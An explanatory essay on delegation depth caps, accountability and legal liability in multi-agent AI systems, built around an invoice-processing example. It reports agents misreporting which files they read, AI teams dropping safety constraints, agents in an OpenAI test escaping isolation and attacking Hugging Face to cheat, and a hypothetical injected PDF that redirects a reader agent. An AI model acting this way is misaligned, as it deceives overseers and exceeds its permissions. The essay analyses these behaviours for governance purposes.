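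Most of the reasons in the table concern cost and stability. A vendor trying to prevent surprise bills can reasonably choose a different cap from a bank that wants to know who approved a payment, so neither should copy the other's default without considering its purpose. The manuals for Claude Code and Codex don't cite measurements to support their numbers. Claude Code's default went from five levels to one and then to three within six months, which suggests Anthropic was still working out what users needed.

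### What happens at the cap?

When the invoice agent reaches the cap, the software refuses the hand-off, but somebody still has to read the scans. The error message should state that the agent has reached a limit, so that the model doesn't keep retrying as if the fault were temporary. For example, when a Claude Code session already has 20 sub-agents running, the error includes an instruction not to retry.

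The invoice agent could then read the scans itself. Claude Code's sub-agents do this at the depth limit and return one summary when they finish. This works if the agent has the necessary tools and permissions. The invoice agent is already allowed to read invoices, but if the reader agent had special software for handwriting, the invoice agent might produce worse results. It shouldn't get extra permissions just because it has reached the cap.

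The invoice agent could instead return the unfinished part to the coordinator, which could appoint the reader directly. The reader would then have depth 1, within the cap, and the coordinator could pass the reader's report to the invoice agent. All three agents would do the same work as before, with the coordinator carrying messages between the other two.

The last option is to ask for an exception. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) describes a July change to Claude Code's guidance, under which the model completes the work directly or asks the user to raise the setting. Raising it is a broad exception, because it gives every sub-agent in the session more room to delegate. Ana's company would do better to allow one extra hand-off, to a named agent, for a single task.

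If the company counts down, it can't make this exception by changing only the invoice agent's delegation, because D1 allows one more hand-off and D2 can therefore allow none. To let the invoice agent appoint the reader, Ana would have to replace D1 with a delegation that allows two more hand-offs, and the coordinator would then have to replace D2 with a delegation that allows one. The company also has to decide whether Ana may do this on her own. If she could raise the cap whenever an agent asked, the cap would be little more than a reminder, so it may be better to require approval from whoever set the cap.

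The right response depends on why the company has the limit. If it set the cap to save money, it makes sense for the invoice agent to finish the work alone. If the software refused the hand-off because the task looked dangerous, the agent shouldn't simply do the task itself. In November 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles a related case. When its safeguards stop a sub-agent, Claude Code now tells the model that launched the sub-agent to try a narrower request or inform the user. Previously, that model would do the work itself.

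## Do depth caps make agent systems safer?

A depth cap keeps a tree of agents from growing without end, and vendors mostly set caps for that reason. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), for example, uses a default limit of 3 because each sub-agent can create sub-agents of its own. The argument that a cap also makes agents safer needs three premises:

1. Each hand-off adds risk.
2. A cap reduces the number of hand-offs instead of hiding them.
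3. The delegation a company loses is worth less than the harm it avoids.

The first premise is plausible because, as Muruaga points out, every agent in a chain gives attackers another target. In the experiments so far, however, what a hand-off leaves out matters more than the number of hand-offs. The second premise holds only where agents have no other way to share work, and the third is supported more by argument than by measurement.

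### Does information get worse with each hand-off?

Calculations of how errors accumulate along a delegation chain are evidence for depth caps only if somebody has measured the error rate. For example, if each hand-off had a 5% chance of introducing a mistake, and the mistakes were independent, a chain of three hand-offs would have a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance of containing at least one. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) likewise assumes an error rate and independent errors to derive a limit on how errors multiply. Its formula also counts agents that work side by side on separate subtasks, so it describes the width of a team, not its depth.

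Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured this loss. Zeng wrote task briefs that each contained twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, and passed them through six hops. The agent at each hop saw only the previous message and had to rewrite all of it. With a strong model, a reader could recover at least 97.3% of the facts after the sixth hop, and most of the small loss came from the first rewriting. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, only 61% to 82% of the facts survived, depending on the message format. A cap would therefore help a company that runs its chain on weak models, though a better model would also help.

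Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third hop of the weak model's chains. The wrong name was still there at the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of the chains, again depending on the format. If Ana's reader agent reports a false bank account, the later agents will probably pass it on intact, and shortening the chain from six hops to two wouldn't correct it.

Agents usually do more than copy a message. Zeng cites a study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such drops happen when each stage changes the content or when the model is weak. When Zeng also had the strong model name the most urgent item at each hop, the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points. Comparing an invoice with an order is harder, so the result may not hold for Ana's chain.

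In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) gave agents a harder job. They had to work out the rules of 56 small text games that Liu had built. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain of eight agents, which lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from having its full history.

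This looks like strong support for the first premise until one sees how Liu separated the causes. When each new agent received the complete record of the earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents cost nothing. In another version, the players still got only 300 characters, but whoever wrote the note could read the full record. On the games with the largest losses, that recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. Most of the damage came from writing summaries of summaries. (Liu's agents also took over from one another, like workers on successive shifts, instead of assigning parts of a task.)

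Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, reached a similar result with maths problems. They compared two versions of a pipeline, keeping the number of stages fixed. In the first, each stage received only the previous stage's output, and in the second it also received the original problem. The worst affected model in a four-stage pipeline, Gemma 3 12B, solved 15.0% of the problems in the first version and 55.5% in the second, compared with 79.5% in a single call. For this model, repeating the original problem recovered more than half of the lost accuracy without removing any hand-offs. Across the models, it increased the amount of text read by a median of 17%. Bu and colleagues tested fairly small models and measured accuracy, not safety.

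*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a safety failure. A reviewing model correctly identified that a task lacked a required approval. Another model call wrote the hand-off to an executor, which chose what to do without seeing the original policy. The executor never took a forbidden action when the hand-off included the reviewer's finding unchanged, but it took one in 60.8% of cases when the hand-off described the approval as someone else's responsibility.

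Sun and colleagues found that hand-offs compressed over several hops weakened the restriction in 97.2% of cases. That figure is limited evidence for depth caps because it doesn't isolate the effect of depth. They changed the wording and format along with the number of hops, and they simulated the whole sequence in a single model response. In a separate comparison, what they call a normal hand-off already weakened the restriction every time.

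They also found a way to repair hand-offs without changing the number of them. They restored four items to 64 damaged hand-offs: the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero, or to 7.0% when they left out the instruction to stop. Ana's company would probably gain more from a fixed field containing "do not pay until someone confirms the new account", which every agent must pass on unchanged, than from a shorter chain.

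### Do teams behave less safely than single agents?

Other experiments, which compare one agent with a team, give better reasons to worry about delegation, but mostly not about its depth. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams met business goals better than single agents did but followed their rules of behaviour less well. In the transcripts, sub-agents concentrated on their own narrow problems and dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole task.

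A follow-up in November, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), investigated why. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model, on two tasks. In one, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In the other, they built a news recommender that had to attract readers without promoting misinformation.

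The table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score fell below the single agent's. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases the software caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
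| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company that tests a model alone, or in one kind of team, can't assume that the result will hold in other settings.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. The coders kept to their own parts of the program. Teams ran the finished software on real data less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The agents chose these behaviours themselves, so the analysis can't prove that the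 behaviours caused the gap.

In this team, every coder received its work from the manager and so had a delegation depth of 1. A cap of 1 would leave the team unchanged, and only a cap of 0 would turn it into a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues instead had the manager write a safety specification and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the sepsis score by an average of 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 24 for a single agent. On the news task, the reorganised team gained 9 points and the single agent gained 12. Forbidding delegation was therefore not consistently better than organising it well. Other remedies, including group chats and having agents review one another's work, didn't reliably help.

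One of their experiments did add a layer, but it can't show whether an extra layer makes agents less ethical. Agents wrote consulting proposals alone, in a flat team of eleven, or in a team of twelve in which a partner delegated through four managers. A language model scored the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7. Under instructions that put business first, Opus 4.7's flat team scored 0.81 below the single agent, and the team with the extra layer scored 0.95 below. But scores were missing for 81 of the 150 single-agent runs. When Srinivasan and colleagues kept only the four scenarios with complete data, the order reversed, with the flat team 0.68 below the single agent and the layered team 0.51 below. A second scoring model again put the layered team further behind than the flat team.

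The structure of a team may matter more than its number of layers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations of single agents and four kinds of team, using the same tools and computing budgets. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, but only 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked their work. A depth cap would treat these two kinds of team alike if they had the same depth. Compared with a single agent, team performance ranged from 81% better on a financial task to 70% worse on a planning task. The study measured errors and task success, so its results bear on safety only indirectly.

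A central coordinator doesn't always protect a team. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread faster when agents worked through a hub than when communication was decentralised. Perhaps a coordinator catches its workers' mistakes if it checks their output, but spreads those mistakes to everyone if it just repeats what it receives. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) calls the direct evidence on flat and hierarchical teams contradictory. *OrgAgent* (2026) found that hierarchical teams generally did better on reasoning tasks than flat teams or single agents, so an added layer can help.

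Even the first hand-off has no consistent effect on safety. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, put a planning agent between a harmful request and the agent that would carry it out. Some models became more likely to comply and others less. The result depended partly on whether the planner refused and partly on whether the second agent was told that the planner had already approved the task. Telling the second agent to judge the task for itself made it much less likely to comply.

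These experiments support the claim that a hand-off can be dangerous when it drops a restriction, passes on a false approval or leaves nobody responsible for the result. A depth cap depends on a stronger claim, that more hand-offs make a system more dangerous. Ana's company could have all three problems with a single hand-off, or avoid them with four.

### The 1999 debate about limiting delegation

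Engineers argued about depth caps long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s, a working group designed the Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), a system of signed digital certificates that granted permissions to their holders. A holder could pass a permission on by issuing another certificate. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) describes three camps within the group that disagreed about how to limit this delegation.

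The first camp wanted no control over delegation. A certificate grants permission to whoever can sign with a particular secret key. A holder who may use a permission but not delegate it can still lend out the key, or keep it and sign requests for someone else. Either way, another party gets to use the permission and no certificate records it. This camp thought that a ban on delegation would fail and might encourage bad security habits.

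The second camp wanted each certificate to either permit or forbid further delegation. Ellison and colleagues give the example of the US Commerce Department letting manufacturers declare encryption software fit for export. If the department wanted a legal agreement with each manufacturer, it would have good reason to stop a manufacturer from passing that power to a company that hadn't signed one.

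The third camp wanted a numeric limit on delegation depth, like the caps in today's agent products, to control how far a permission could spread. This was SPKI's original design, but the group dropped it for two reasons. Nobody could predict the right depth, because a holder might always need one more level, for instance to create a temporary key for a laptop. A depth cap also didn't limit the width of the delegation tree, so it didn't control the spread of permissions very tightly.

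The group chose a yes-or-no setting for whether a recipient may delegate further. This still limits delegation, but nobody has to choose the depth in advance. Ellison and colleagues describe how the US Secretary of Defense could delegate access through a military firewall without knowing how many ranks the delegation would pass through. Each subordinate would receive the access together with the right to delegate it, until somebody gave an enlisted soldier access without that right.

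The group also answered the first camp, assuming that people would value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would hold the keys and prevent copying. Ellison and colleagues admit that hardware can't stop a proxy, though they thought that a lack of network connections might hinder one. These replies are weaker for AI agents, because most agents work through a network connection and an agent doesn't have a person's reasons to guard a key that carries its name.

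Whether a cap reduces hand-offs therefore depends on the system. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents, describes one that switches off its delegation tools at the maximum depth. If such an agent also can't start other programs, share its credentials or leave work in a shared file, the cap does reduce hand-offs. An agent that deals with other companies' software usually has more ways around a cap.

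The company can't tell from the registry which of these has happened, because the number of recorded hand-offs will fall either way. It would need to look for signs of hidden hand-offs, such as one credential starting to appear on two machines, or an agent that has just reached the cap suddenly making many more requests, of kinds it never made before.

### Karp's objection

Alan Karp, who has advocated capability-based security for decades, revived the first camp's argument in September 2026 and applied it to AI agents. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026), he argues that limits on delegation often make a system less secure, and gives two cases.

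The first is a cap of 3 that works until a partner changes its software. Suppose Ana's coordinator is at depth 0 and her invoice agent is at depth 1. The work then goes to an outside scanning firm, where an intake agent at depth 2 passes it to a reader agent at depth 3. The firm later improves its security by adding an agent that must countersign each request before the reader sees it. This moves the reader to depth 4, so the cap stops the work, although Ana's company has changed nothing and may not know about the new step. According to Karp, the underlying mistake is to assume that one business can know how another organises its work.

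In the second case, an agent at the cap has permission to search and change a database. It needs to run a search using a program that isn't fully trusted. The safe way would be to give the program a credential that allows only searching, but the cap forbids this further delegation. The agent may hand over its own credential instead. If this were Ana's supplier database, a program that needed only to look up a supplier could then change the supplier's bank account, and the log would attribute the change to the invoice agent.

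In this case, the cap prevents narrowing, one of the main protections against a deceived agent. It also makes the record of who did what less reliable, because two parties now use one credential. Karp adds that people who can't share credentials can still make requests for each other, and compares this to letting someone work under your login.

A small calculation shows when a cap would backfire. Suppose it blocks n hand-offs, each with an expected harm of h. A share f of the blocked agents find a workaround, and each workaround does k times as much harm on average as an open hand-off would have done. The cap reduces harm only if:

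f × k × n × h < n × h, or f × k < 1

If sharing a full credential is ten times as dangerous as passing on a narrow one, the cap increases risk once more than a tenth of the agents it blocks share a full credential instead. This calculation leaves out the value of the work that doesn't get done, which would count further against the cap.

Nobody can yet put reliable numbers into this formula. Karp reports seeing the problem many times as a consultant but gives no counts, and neither do Ellison and colleagues. Both also had in mind people, or programs that people had written for a purpose. Language models might share credentials either more or less often than people do.

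### What does a company lose by limiting delegation?

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran an experiment that resembles a cap of 0. In 1,200 runs, they asked six models from Anthropic and OpenAI to review collections of files. The agents had to use sub-agents in half the runs and do all the work themselves in the other half.

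Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file, and an agent can't report a problem it hasn't seen. In the main experiment, where agents could choose whether to delegate, they reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. If Ana's company banned delegation for a large review of old invoices, it might miss some errors that a team of agents would have found.

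When delegating agents left files unread, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model. Among incomplete reviews by Anthropic's models, misleading reports were more common with delegation than without it. Nearly all incomplete reviews by OpenAI's models were misleading, with or without delegation. The company would need to check which files the agents had opened, whatever cap it chose.

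In much ordinary use, a depth cap above 0 may interfere very little because agents rarely reach it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examined 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions, found that only 7.8% created a sub-agent, and described the teams as "almost flat". A cap that agents rarely reach will seldom prevent harm, although it can still stop a rare runaway process.

Harder tasks may need more depth. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), self-organising agents formed chains averaging 1.22 in length on the simplest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest. The difference is small, but it fits the SPKI group's conclusion that nobody can choose the right depth in advance for every task.

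A depth cap might not limit how many sub-agents an agent creates at once. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that coding agents generally used more sub-agents on harder tasks. Codex's peaks averaged one to three sub-agents. In one comparison, Kimi Code created an average of 67, with about 37 existing at once at the peak.

### Can a better cap avoid the workarounds?

The first reply to Karp is to use keys that nobody can copy. The agent at the cap could no longer give its credential to the half-trusted program, so the program couldn't change supplier records on its own. But the agent could still act as a proxy and send any request the program gave it. That is safer than sharing the key only if the agent, or some software around it, checks each request and refuses anything except a search. Uncopyable keys also wouldn't fix the countersigning case, because the firm's extra agent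 would still exceed the cap.

A second reply is to stop counting hand-offs that only narrow authority. Even at the cap, the agent could then give the program permission to search, because it wouldn't pass on the permission to change records. If each uncounted hand-off must remove at least one right, a scope with m separate rights allows at most m − 1 of these hand-offs in a chain, since the last recipient needs at least one right. With two rights, searching and changing, the limit is one uncounted hand-off. With separate rights to 1,000 files, there could be 999, so the company would still need a limit on the total number of agents.

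This rule helps less with the countersigning agent, which may have to pass on exactly the right it received. It also depends on narrower rights being safer to share. An agent with access to every supplier contract could give an unknown program access to just one, and that might be the one a competitor wants.

The company could instead allow exceptions and log them. When the scanning firm adds its new step, the software could permit one more hand-off, record who received which permission, and alert the person who set the cap. Ana's invoices would still be processed while somebody asked the firm what had changed. This is reasonable for reading scans, but a payment to a criminal's account may be impossible to recover by the time anyone reads the log.

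The most promising reply is to cap delegation only for risky actions. Ana's company could set a cap of 0 for making payments and changing supplier records, so only the coordinator could do either. It could let agents delegate reading and searching much further. Both of Karp's cases would then work, since the reader only needs to read scans and the half-trusted program only needs to search. Agents would also have less reason to share a powerful credential, because they could openly pass on the harmless part of it.

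A cap of 0 on payments is also easier to justify than a general cap of 3, because the company only has to decide that it wants a direct link between Ana and whichever agent spends her money. It doesn't have to predict how many agents a task will need. The Commerce Department might want a direct agreement with each manufacturer for similar reasons. This is SPKI's yes-or-no choice, made separately for each kind of action. The company still has to list the risky actions, and it will sometimes get the list wrong. It also has to ban dangerous combinations of actions.

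### Would "please do not delegate" work on software?

As an alternative, Karp suggests that a credential could carry the message "Please do not delegate", or a policy about when to delegate. The system would still accept a delegation that broke the rule, but the holder would have to give a reason. Karp expects most people to obey a policy unless it stops them from doing their jobs, and thinks the logged reasons would show the company where its policy needs to change.

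This suits a careful employee better than an agent that someone may have deceived. A supplier's PDF could contain an instruction for the reader agent to pass its folder to an outside "verification service", with the reason "required for fraud checks". The agent might copy that reason into the log in good faith. An agent can also make hundreds of exceptions in the time it takes a person to review one. Software outside the model therefore still has to enforce strict limits, as *Overlaying Governance* recommends.

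Smyth and colleagues found that agents often misreport which files they have read, so an agent's account of why it had to delegate would be doubtful evidence too. The log should also contain facts that ordinary software has recorded, such as the receiving agent's identity, the exact permission granted and the document the delegator had just opened.

Karp is right, though, that a refusal may not stop further attempts. The agents in OpenAI's July test got around their isolation, so programs can look for workarounds as people do. *Overlaying Governance* also accepts that nobody can prevent all misuse of agents whose activities keep changing, and calls for reliable records as well as limits. An agent that can request an exception has less reason to look for a hidden way around a limit.

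A request may also be the only option Ana's company has outside its own systems. Once the scanning firm has the scans, it can share them among its own agents under its own credentials, and the company can't count those hand-offs. The company can ask the firm not to pass the scans to anyone else, put that in the contract and require a record of any exception.

Within its own systems, the company could combine a request with a firm limit. Software outside the model would refuse any delegation of the power to pay. The credential would carry a request that agents not delegate read access beyond depth 2, but the software would allow and record exceptions up to a higher limit. If the log showed the scanning firm's countersigning agent at depth 3 and its reader at depth 4 every day for a month, someone could confirm the arrangement with the firm and raise the limit for that firm alone.

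## Who answers for what a sub-agent does?

Ana's company can't count the hand-offs within the outside scanning firm, so it has to care more about who pays when one goes wrong. Suppose the firm's reader agent reports the wrong bank account for invoice 117, the invoice agent misses the error, and the coordinator pays €4,200 to a stranger. If the bank can't get the money back, four parties might have to answer for the loss.

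| Who | Why they might answer | Evidence from the registry and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | She delegated more than she was entitled to, or approved the payment carelessly | Her signed delegation; the approval request as she saw it; her reply and how long she took |
| Her employer | Its agents made the payment, and it chose the checks | The coordinator's entry and owner; the payment log; a record of which checks ran |
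| The reader's operator | Its agent misread the account number | The original scan; the reader's signed report; the software version; the contract |
| The model's developer | The model had a fault that its customers couldn't reasonably have guarded against | The exact model version; its full input and output; repeated runs on the same scan |

The scan and the reader's report matter most in deciding who is at fault. If the scan shows the right number and the report a wrong one, the reader made the mistake and the scanning firm has to explain it. But if a fraudster forged the invoice, the reader copied the number on it correctly, and the fault lies mainly with whoever let the company pay an unchecked account. The payment log looks the same in both cases, so a company that kept only that log couldn't tell which had happened.

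None of this evidence helps much if the coordinator pays under Ana's own login, because investigators can't tell whether she or the coordinator acted. The OpenID Foundation (2026) reported in March that its members had seen AI assistants at private equity firms log in to email and document systems as their users.

A record that Ana approved the payment may not settle who is responsible either. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change agents' proposals, and how quickly they respond. If Ana approved 300 payments last month, spent two seconds on each and refused none, her approval of invoice 117 is poor evidence that anyone checked it. It is also a weak reason to blame her, since her employer designed a process that sent her 300 requests.

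The case against the model's developer is the hardest to prove. The company would have to rule out the scanning firm's instructions, that firm's other software and a smudged scan as the cause. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, one repeat run would prove little. The company would need many runs on the same version of the model, which the developer may have retired by then.

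The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims against developers easier by treating software as a product and letting an injured person claim for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But it covers harm to individuals, such as injury or damage to private property, and not a company's loss from paying the wrong account, so Ana's employer would probably have to rely on its contracts.

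### How agency law treats sub-agents

Lawyers dealt with sub-agents that were people and companies long before there were software ones. They traditionally start from a presumption that an agent may not delegate its power further, because the principal chose that agent for its judgement and honesty and had no say in choosing a substitute.

California's civil code turns the presumption into a rule with four exceptions, which Public.law's *Civil Code section 2349* reproduces. Unless the principal forbids it, an agent may delegate when:

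1. the act is purely mechanical;
2. the agent can't do the act itself and the sub-agent lawfully can;
3. local custom allows it; or
4. the principal has specially authorised it.

If Ana's agents were people, the reader agent's copying of numbers off a page might count as mechanical. Deciding whether an invoice matches its order probably wouldn't, because that takes judgement. A vendor might argue that coordinator agents customarily appoint helpers, but a few years of practice is a weak basis for a custom. The fourth exception is the safest, and a registry can document it. If D1, Ana's delegation to the coordinator, allows two remaining hops, it serves as her written permission for two further appointments, and if it allows zero, it serves as a refusal.

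Who answers for a sub-agent depends on whether the agent had authority to appoint it. Under the 1872 text in Counsel Stack's *California § 2350*, an agent that appoints a sub-agent without authority becomes its principal, and the original principal has no connection with the sub-agent. A lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the original principal just as the first agent does. The first agent is then not responsible to outsiders for what the sub-agent does, under the provision in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

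The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes US law, and judges often consult it but don't have to follow it. Under its rule, whoever appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. A human coordinator might therefore have to compensate Ana for the reader's mistake, even if California law prevented the supplier from suing the coordinator over it.

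A principal can also be bound by an act it never permitted. Under the Restatement, this happens when the principal's own words or conduct give an outsider good reason to believe that the agent has authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It can continue after the agent's actual authority ends, until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority.

A delay in revoking a delegation may therefore create legal liability. Suppose Ana withdraws D1, but her company's registry takes 15 minutes to stop listing it as valid. If the scanning firm checks the registry in that time and accepts a job from the coordinator, the firm has a good argument that Ana's company must pay for the work.

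### Software can't be an agent in law

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The coordinator isn't a legal person and can't give that consent. It also owns nothing to compensate anyone with, and it owes Ana no duty of loyalty. The rule that an appointing agent answers to the principal therefore applies to nobody when the coordinator appoints the invoice agent.

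A lawyer would see the chain as the employer, Ana and the scanning firm, with several pieces of software in between. If the employer ran all three agents itself, it would be using its own tools, however many hand-offs the registry recorded. Legal responsibility can move only where the work passes from one person or company to another. Adding a column to the registry's agent table for the legal entity that operates each agent would help an auditor find those points immediately.

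Even the scanning firm may not be an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement requires the principal to have control over the agent, and a firm that decides for itself how to read scans may be an ordinary contractor. Its duties would then come mainly from its contract with Ana's employer.

Some of the other rules depend on what an agent believes or intends. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act as it does. A court can question an employee about that belief, but for the coordinator it would probably have to ask how a reasonable person would have understood the written instructions.

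The rule on employees would transfer even less well. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work, but not for independent conduct that they didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The agents in OpenAI's July test attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their tasks, which was not one of OpenAI's purposes. If they had been employees, OpenAI might have argued that the attack was outside the scope of their work. It would be perverse to let a company avoid liability because its software had departed too far from its task, especially as there is no employee to sue instead.

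### What public bodies ask for

US agencies have so far published questions and advice on AI agents' identities, none of which binds private companies. In a February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation so firmly that nobody could later deny them, and how to link an agent's identity to the human who approves its actions. The paper doesn't propose a registry or a cap on delegation depth.

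NIST's August article supports narrowing authority at each delegation but sets no limit on the number of delegations. It also advises tying each agent to the user or system that operates it. But a system can't be held responsible for a loss, so somebody still has to record which person or company runs the system.

NIST's work has moved slowly since then. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme entry for a NIST talk on November 10, reports more than 600 formal responses to the February paper and describes the demonstration project as still planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's official page, announces a summary of those responses and invites more comments on a rolling basis. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where NIST used to write "AI".) NIST (2026) did finalise its token guidance on September 15, and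 Booth's design advice followed in October.

The security agencies have been more specific about registries. On May 1, cybersecurity authorities from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The guide is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). It is also advisory, and recommends keeping a trusted registry of authorised agents, comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent that isn't listed.

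Singapore's framework has the most detailed guidance on who should be responsible. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA advises organisations to issue every agent's identity from one central system, record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person, and tie it to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Tying a sub-agent to a supervising agent is risky because, if nobody has tied the supervising agent to a person, the registry won't show who is responsible for either.

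IMDA's advice on limits doesn't include a depth cap. IMDA says an agent's authority should generally be non-transferable. Read strictly, that would stop an agent from passing on any of its permissions. But the framework also describes supervisor agents that call on specialist agents, so IMDA presumably expects each specialist to get its own permissions from the central system. Ana's company could do this by having the authorisation server issue the reader agent's permissions directly, while the registry still recorded who gave it the task.

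One of the framework's case studies closely resembles Ana's work. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the amount it may transfer. Separate hardware checks every action against the credential and logs the ones it blocks. If something goes wrong, the company knows which director authorised that run and on what terms. This is the company's own account, and IMDA doesn't report an independent test.

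The EU's AI Act is binding but has no rules on delegation between agents. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants, the organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Checking invoices probably isn't a high-risk use. The Act's duties take effect in stages.

| Document | Binding? | Registry of agents | Responsible person | Depth limit |
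|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST paper, February | No | None | Asks how to link agents to people | None |
| NIST article, August | No | Notes that vendors are building them | The user or system operating the agent | None |
| IMDA framework | No | Central catalogue | A person, department or supervising agent | None in its advice on limits |
| EU AI Act | Yes | A database of many high-risk systems, but not of individual agents | Competent overseers for high-risk uses | None |
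| California Civil Code | Yes, for people and companies | None | The principal or the appointing agent, depending on permission | No number, but delegation needs an exception |

The only binding rule in the table about passing a task on is a nineteenth-century California statute written for people. AEGIS's requirement that every system publish a maximum delegation depth comes from a private draft. A company that adopts a depth cap today follows its own judgement or its vendor's default, and it can't assume that the cap will protect it from liability.

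### Should the party at the top always answer?

One rule would hold the party at the top of the chain responsible for everything below it. That party chose to work through agents and gets the benefit, so it should bear the foreseeable losses. Someone who suffers a loss wouldn't have to work out which agent caused it. The rule would also give the party at the top a reason to choose its partners carefully and keep good records.

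The top has to mean the organisation that deploys the agents, as in IMDA's framework. The registry names Ana as the principal, but she was doing her job and couldn't have inspected the scanning firm's software, so the registry should also record whom she was working for.

The alternative is to divide responsibility according to who controlled what. IMDA recommends setting out each side's obligations in contracts, including security and data protection. It also recommends asking outside suppliers for a separate identity token for each agent and logs of what their agents do. Dividing responsibility by control puts pressure on the party best able to prevent the mistake. But it requires evidence from every company in the chain, and each has a reason to blame the others.

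The two rules give different results for invoice 117. Suppose the reader misread a clear scan, and Ana's company failed to compare the number with its own supplier records. The supplier still hasn't received its €4,200, and a court or arbitrator decides the scanning firm was 70% at fault and the company 30%.

| Rule | Whom the supplier can claim from | Final cost if the firm can pay | Final cost if the firm is bankrupt |
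|---|---|---|---|
| The top always answers | Company, €4,200 | Company €4,200 | Company €4,200 |
| Responsibility is divided | Firm, €2,940; company, €1,260 | Firm €2,940; company €1,260 | Supplier €2,940; company €1,260 |
| The top answers, then recovers the firm's share | Company, €4,200 | Firm €2,940; company €1,260 | Company €4,200 |

Under the first rule, the scanning firm pays nothing for its own mistake, so it has less reason to improve the reader. Under the second, the supplier could lose €2,940 because of a firm it didn't choose and may never have heard of. The third rule avoids both problems. It also resembles the Restatement's rule that whoever appoints a sub-agent answers to the principal for it. Ordinary contract law already gives much the same result for an unpaid invoice, because the company owes the supplier and paying somebody else doesn't normally settle the debt.

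Under the third rule, the company still needs evidence to recover the firm's 70%. If the firm has deleted the scan, nobody can show whether the reader misread it or faithfully copied a forgery. The contract could require both companies to keep the scan, the reader's report and the delegation records for a fixed time, and make a party that can't produce its records bear the disputed share.

The contract could also make the firm answerable for any other company it brings in. This would partly replace a depth cap where the company can't count hand-offs. The firm could add a countersigning agent, as in Karp's example, without asking the company, because it would still have to pay if the new step caused an error. If the company's main worry was confidentiality, it would need to ban sharing the scans separately, since compensation doesn't make a leaked document secret again.

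Neither rule works if nobody can say who is at the top of the chain, as in the Grok case or when a chain begins with a shared API key. A rule that whoever is at the top always answers is also hard on private individuals. If someone asks a personal agent to book a holiday and it hires four others, that rule would put the loss on the person least able to check any of them. For consumers, it would make more sense for the company that sells the agent to answer first and then recover the money from the others.
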